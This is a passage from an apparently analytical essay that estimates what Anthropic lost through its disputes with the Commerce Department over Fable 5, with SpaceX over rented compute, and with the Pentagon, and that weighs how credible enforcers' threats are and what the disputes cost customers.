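A tenth is probably too high, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that customers could not have become dependent on it so quickly. Opus was also an obvious substitute for many of them, though Anthropic charged half as much for its output, at $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) compared with $50 for Fable 5. The third row is based on the assumptions that customers used Opus as much as they had used Fable 5 and that its other prices were also half as high. Anthropic may have lost even less, since it was short of computing power and could use the freed chips to serve other customers.

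Duration is much harder to predict. The January date is the late end of an 80% range for the model's return in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The company's midpoint estimate on 18 June was 22 July, three weeks later than the model actually returned. In a seven-month suspension, many customers would have moved to Opus or to a rival, so $3 billion is only a rough guide.

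These are the costs of the order, and only part of them came from Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model voluntarily. If Anthropic would have needed 12 days to fix the filter anyway, the refusal accounts for the other six of the 18 days, or about $77 million under the first row's assumptions.

FutureSearch updated its financial forecasts for Anthropic during the suspension. It left its forecast of yearly revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion but cut its estimate of the chance of a share sale by that month from 88% to 78%. The low end of its range for the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after Commerce lifted the order. These are one forecaster's estimates, but it is reasonable to think that the order worried investors more than it reduced sales. A developer planning to raise money soon should count investors' worry as a cost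 even if its customers stay.

### Taking back Colossus

Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month to rent chips. If SpaceX takes back the chips because Anthropic refuses a safety condition, it loses that rent every month until it finds another use for them. If it finds a new tenant at the same price after three months, it loses $3.75 billion. If it finds one immediately but has to charge 10% less, it loses $3 billion over two years.

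The sums involved have grown since then. Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity under their later agreements in December 2026, after which Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Three months without a tenant would then cost SpaceX about $9.3 billion. Giving 90 days' notice is much cheaper for SpaceX than cutting off supply at once, because Anthropic keeps paying while SpaceX looks for a new tenant.

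Anthropic might lose more per month than SpaceX would. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It took in about $1.82 in revenue for each dollar of that spending. If it had to reduce its service to customers in proportion, losing $1.25 billion of compute a month would cost it about $2.3 billion a month in sales. But most of its compute goes to research and development, so it could keep serving customers and delay new models instead. How much that delay costs depends on whether a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

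### When an enforcer's threat is believable

An enforcer will probably carry out a threat if doing so would hurt it less than backing down, which would leave the danger in place and make its next threat less believable. Suppose SpaceX values a safeguard at $1 billion and thinks backing down would do $500 million of damage to its reputation. On the May terms, it should be willing to leave the chips unrented for up to about five weeks. If SpaceX expects to need longer to find a new tenant, Anthropic has good reason to doubt the threat.

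The state of the market can matter more than how determined the enforcer is. When compute is scarce, SpaceX can replace Anthropic quickly, while Anthropic struggles to replace SpaceX. In a slump, SpaceX is the one that struggles to find a replacement. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index had fallen more than 11% from early October to 19 November, partly because investors worried that AI spending would not pay off, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). SpaceX has also agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers with the investment firm Apollo (unrelated to Apollo Research), according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. SpaceX will probably owe payments on the leased equipment whether or not anyone rents it.

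A customer that carries out a threat to drop its supplier loses the supplier's service. In early March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud and was in active use, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, but moving the work took much longer. In mid-June, more than three months later, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon was fighting a war at the time, so the switch may have caused problems that nobody has made public.

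Even so, the Pentagon carried out its threat. The officials who make such a decision don't personally bear the disruption, whereas SpaceX's managers have to explain missing rent to shareholders. A developer therefore shouldn't readily assume that a government will drop a threat because carrying it out would hurt the government too. The Pentagon also says it will no longer rely on a single AI provider, which makes its next threat less disruptive to carry out and more credible. If it had set up a second system before it threatened Anthropic, it would have had a smaller gap in service and a stronger position in the talks.

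A buyer's threat to leave is believable because rival developers want the contract, but a supplier's threat to withhold chips is weaker if the developer can buy them from a rival. The supplier may also lose the customer permanently. Governments run the same risk when they restrict exports. Weiss Ratings argues that American limits on chip-making equipment led the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix to approve Chinese toolmakers for their factories in China. Weiss Ratings writes for investors and offers this as a warning, but a company that has tested a second supplier's machines can switch to them more easily next time.

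### Costs to everyone else

These disputes harm customers, who have no say in them. Legion, the legal-software company that sued the government, lost access to Fable 5 without warning while building a product on it. Other companies did not notice the loss straight away, because they had set automated tasks to use Anthropic's latest model and the tasks stopped without an alert when it disappeared. Mayur Upadhyaya, the head of the software company APIContext, described this in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, based on a conversation with a manager at a large cloud company. His account is second-hand and includes no count of the companies affected, but software that always chooses the newest model would fail in this way.

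The total could be large even if each customer loses little. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If each used 20 hours of engineers' time, at $100 an hour, to move away from Fable 5 and back, together they would spend about $24 million. The estimate is only an illustration, since many of these customers probably never used the model, and it leaves out lost sales.

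The Pentagon dispute imposed costs on companies that were not part of it. Contractors that use Claude in government work remain exposed to breaches of contract and interrupted service until Anthropic wins, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They pay lawyers and engineers to prepare for a possible order to remove Claude.

An enforcer can avoid much of the harm to customers by giving them time to adjust, as OpenAI did with Cursor. A developer that plans to refuse should also warn its customers about the dispute so they can prepare.

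### Do customers find a second supplier?

Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second model ready, but this may cost more than it saves. Suppose an outage costs a company $20,000 a day, lasts 18 days, and has a 5% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is $18,000 a year. A backup that prevents two-thirds of that loss is worth at most $12,000 a year, which would pay for very little testing. For a company like Legion, which said its survival was at stake, a backup is worth far more.

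Control Risks suggests that companies first find out which tasks need a frontier model. Many tasks can run on smaller models that the company hosts itself, which no supplier or government can switch off overnight. This seems more practical than maintaining two versions of everything, and it often saves money.

The public evidence that customers have diversified since June is mostly anecdotal. Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the software-security company Black Duck, told SC Media UK that security leaders had become wary of models that can vanish from the market. He also said Gulf states were working together to use open models, including Chinese ones. Neither remark shows how much business Anthropic or any other American developer lost. A customer that adds a second supplier may also keep increasing its monthly spending on Claude, so its caution would not show in Anthropic's accounts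 until the next dispute.

### What Anthropic's growth can tell us

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, a period that included the Pentagon dispute and most of the Fable 5 suspension. Investors valued the company at about $380 billion in February and $1.5 trillion in November, when its initial public offering raised more than any before it. Customers and investors did not abandon Anthropic over its refusals, which would have been the worst outcome. A developer can keep growing very fast after angering its government twice if demand for its product is strong enough.

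The revenue figures don't show that refusing was cheap. A loss of $230 million would have been 2% of second-quarter revenue, too little to notice in the total when sales grew 45% in three months. The California court also issued its injunction against most of the Pentagon's measures about four weeks after officials announced them, so the growth is weak evidence of what the full ban would have done.

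The figures on existing customers have the same weakness. For every $100 these customers spent a year earlier, they now spent about $900 as a group, even after subtracting those who left, according to The Indian Express. But if customers who accounted for 10% of the earlier spending had all left, the rest would have produced the same result by increasing their spending tenfold instead of ninefold. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of average size would cost about 5% of revenue, seven times the Pentagon contract at its yearly maximum. Before refusing a government, a developer should check how much business its largest customers do with that government.

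Growth slowed in the third quarter, after the suspension, but this is not good evidence that the suspension did harm either. Mowshowitz blames unpopular versions of Opus, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and concerns about how Fable 5 retains customers' data, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. The share price is just as hard to interpret. Some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after seeing some of its finances. A change that large would hide any discount for political risk.

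Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions, but in its prospectus it gives no amount, saying only that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions. It could make a much better estimate from its own sales records. For example, if defence contractors were spending $100 million a year on Claude in January and doubled that by June, while similar companies tripled their spending, the dispute probably cost Anthropic about $100 million a year, the difference between the $300 million the contractors would have reached at the same growth rate and the $200 million they did reach.
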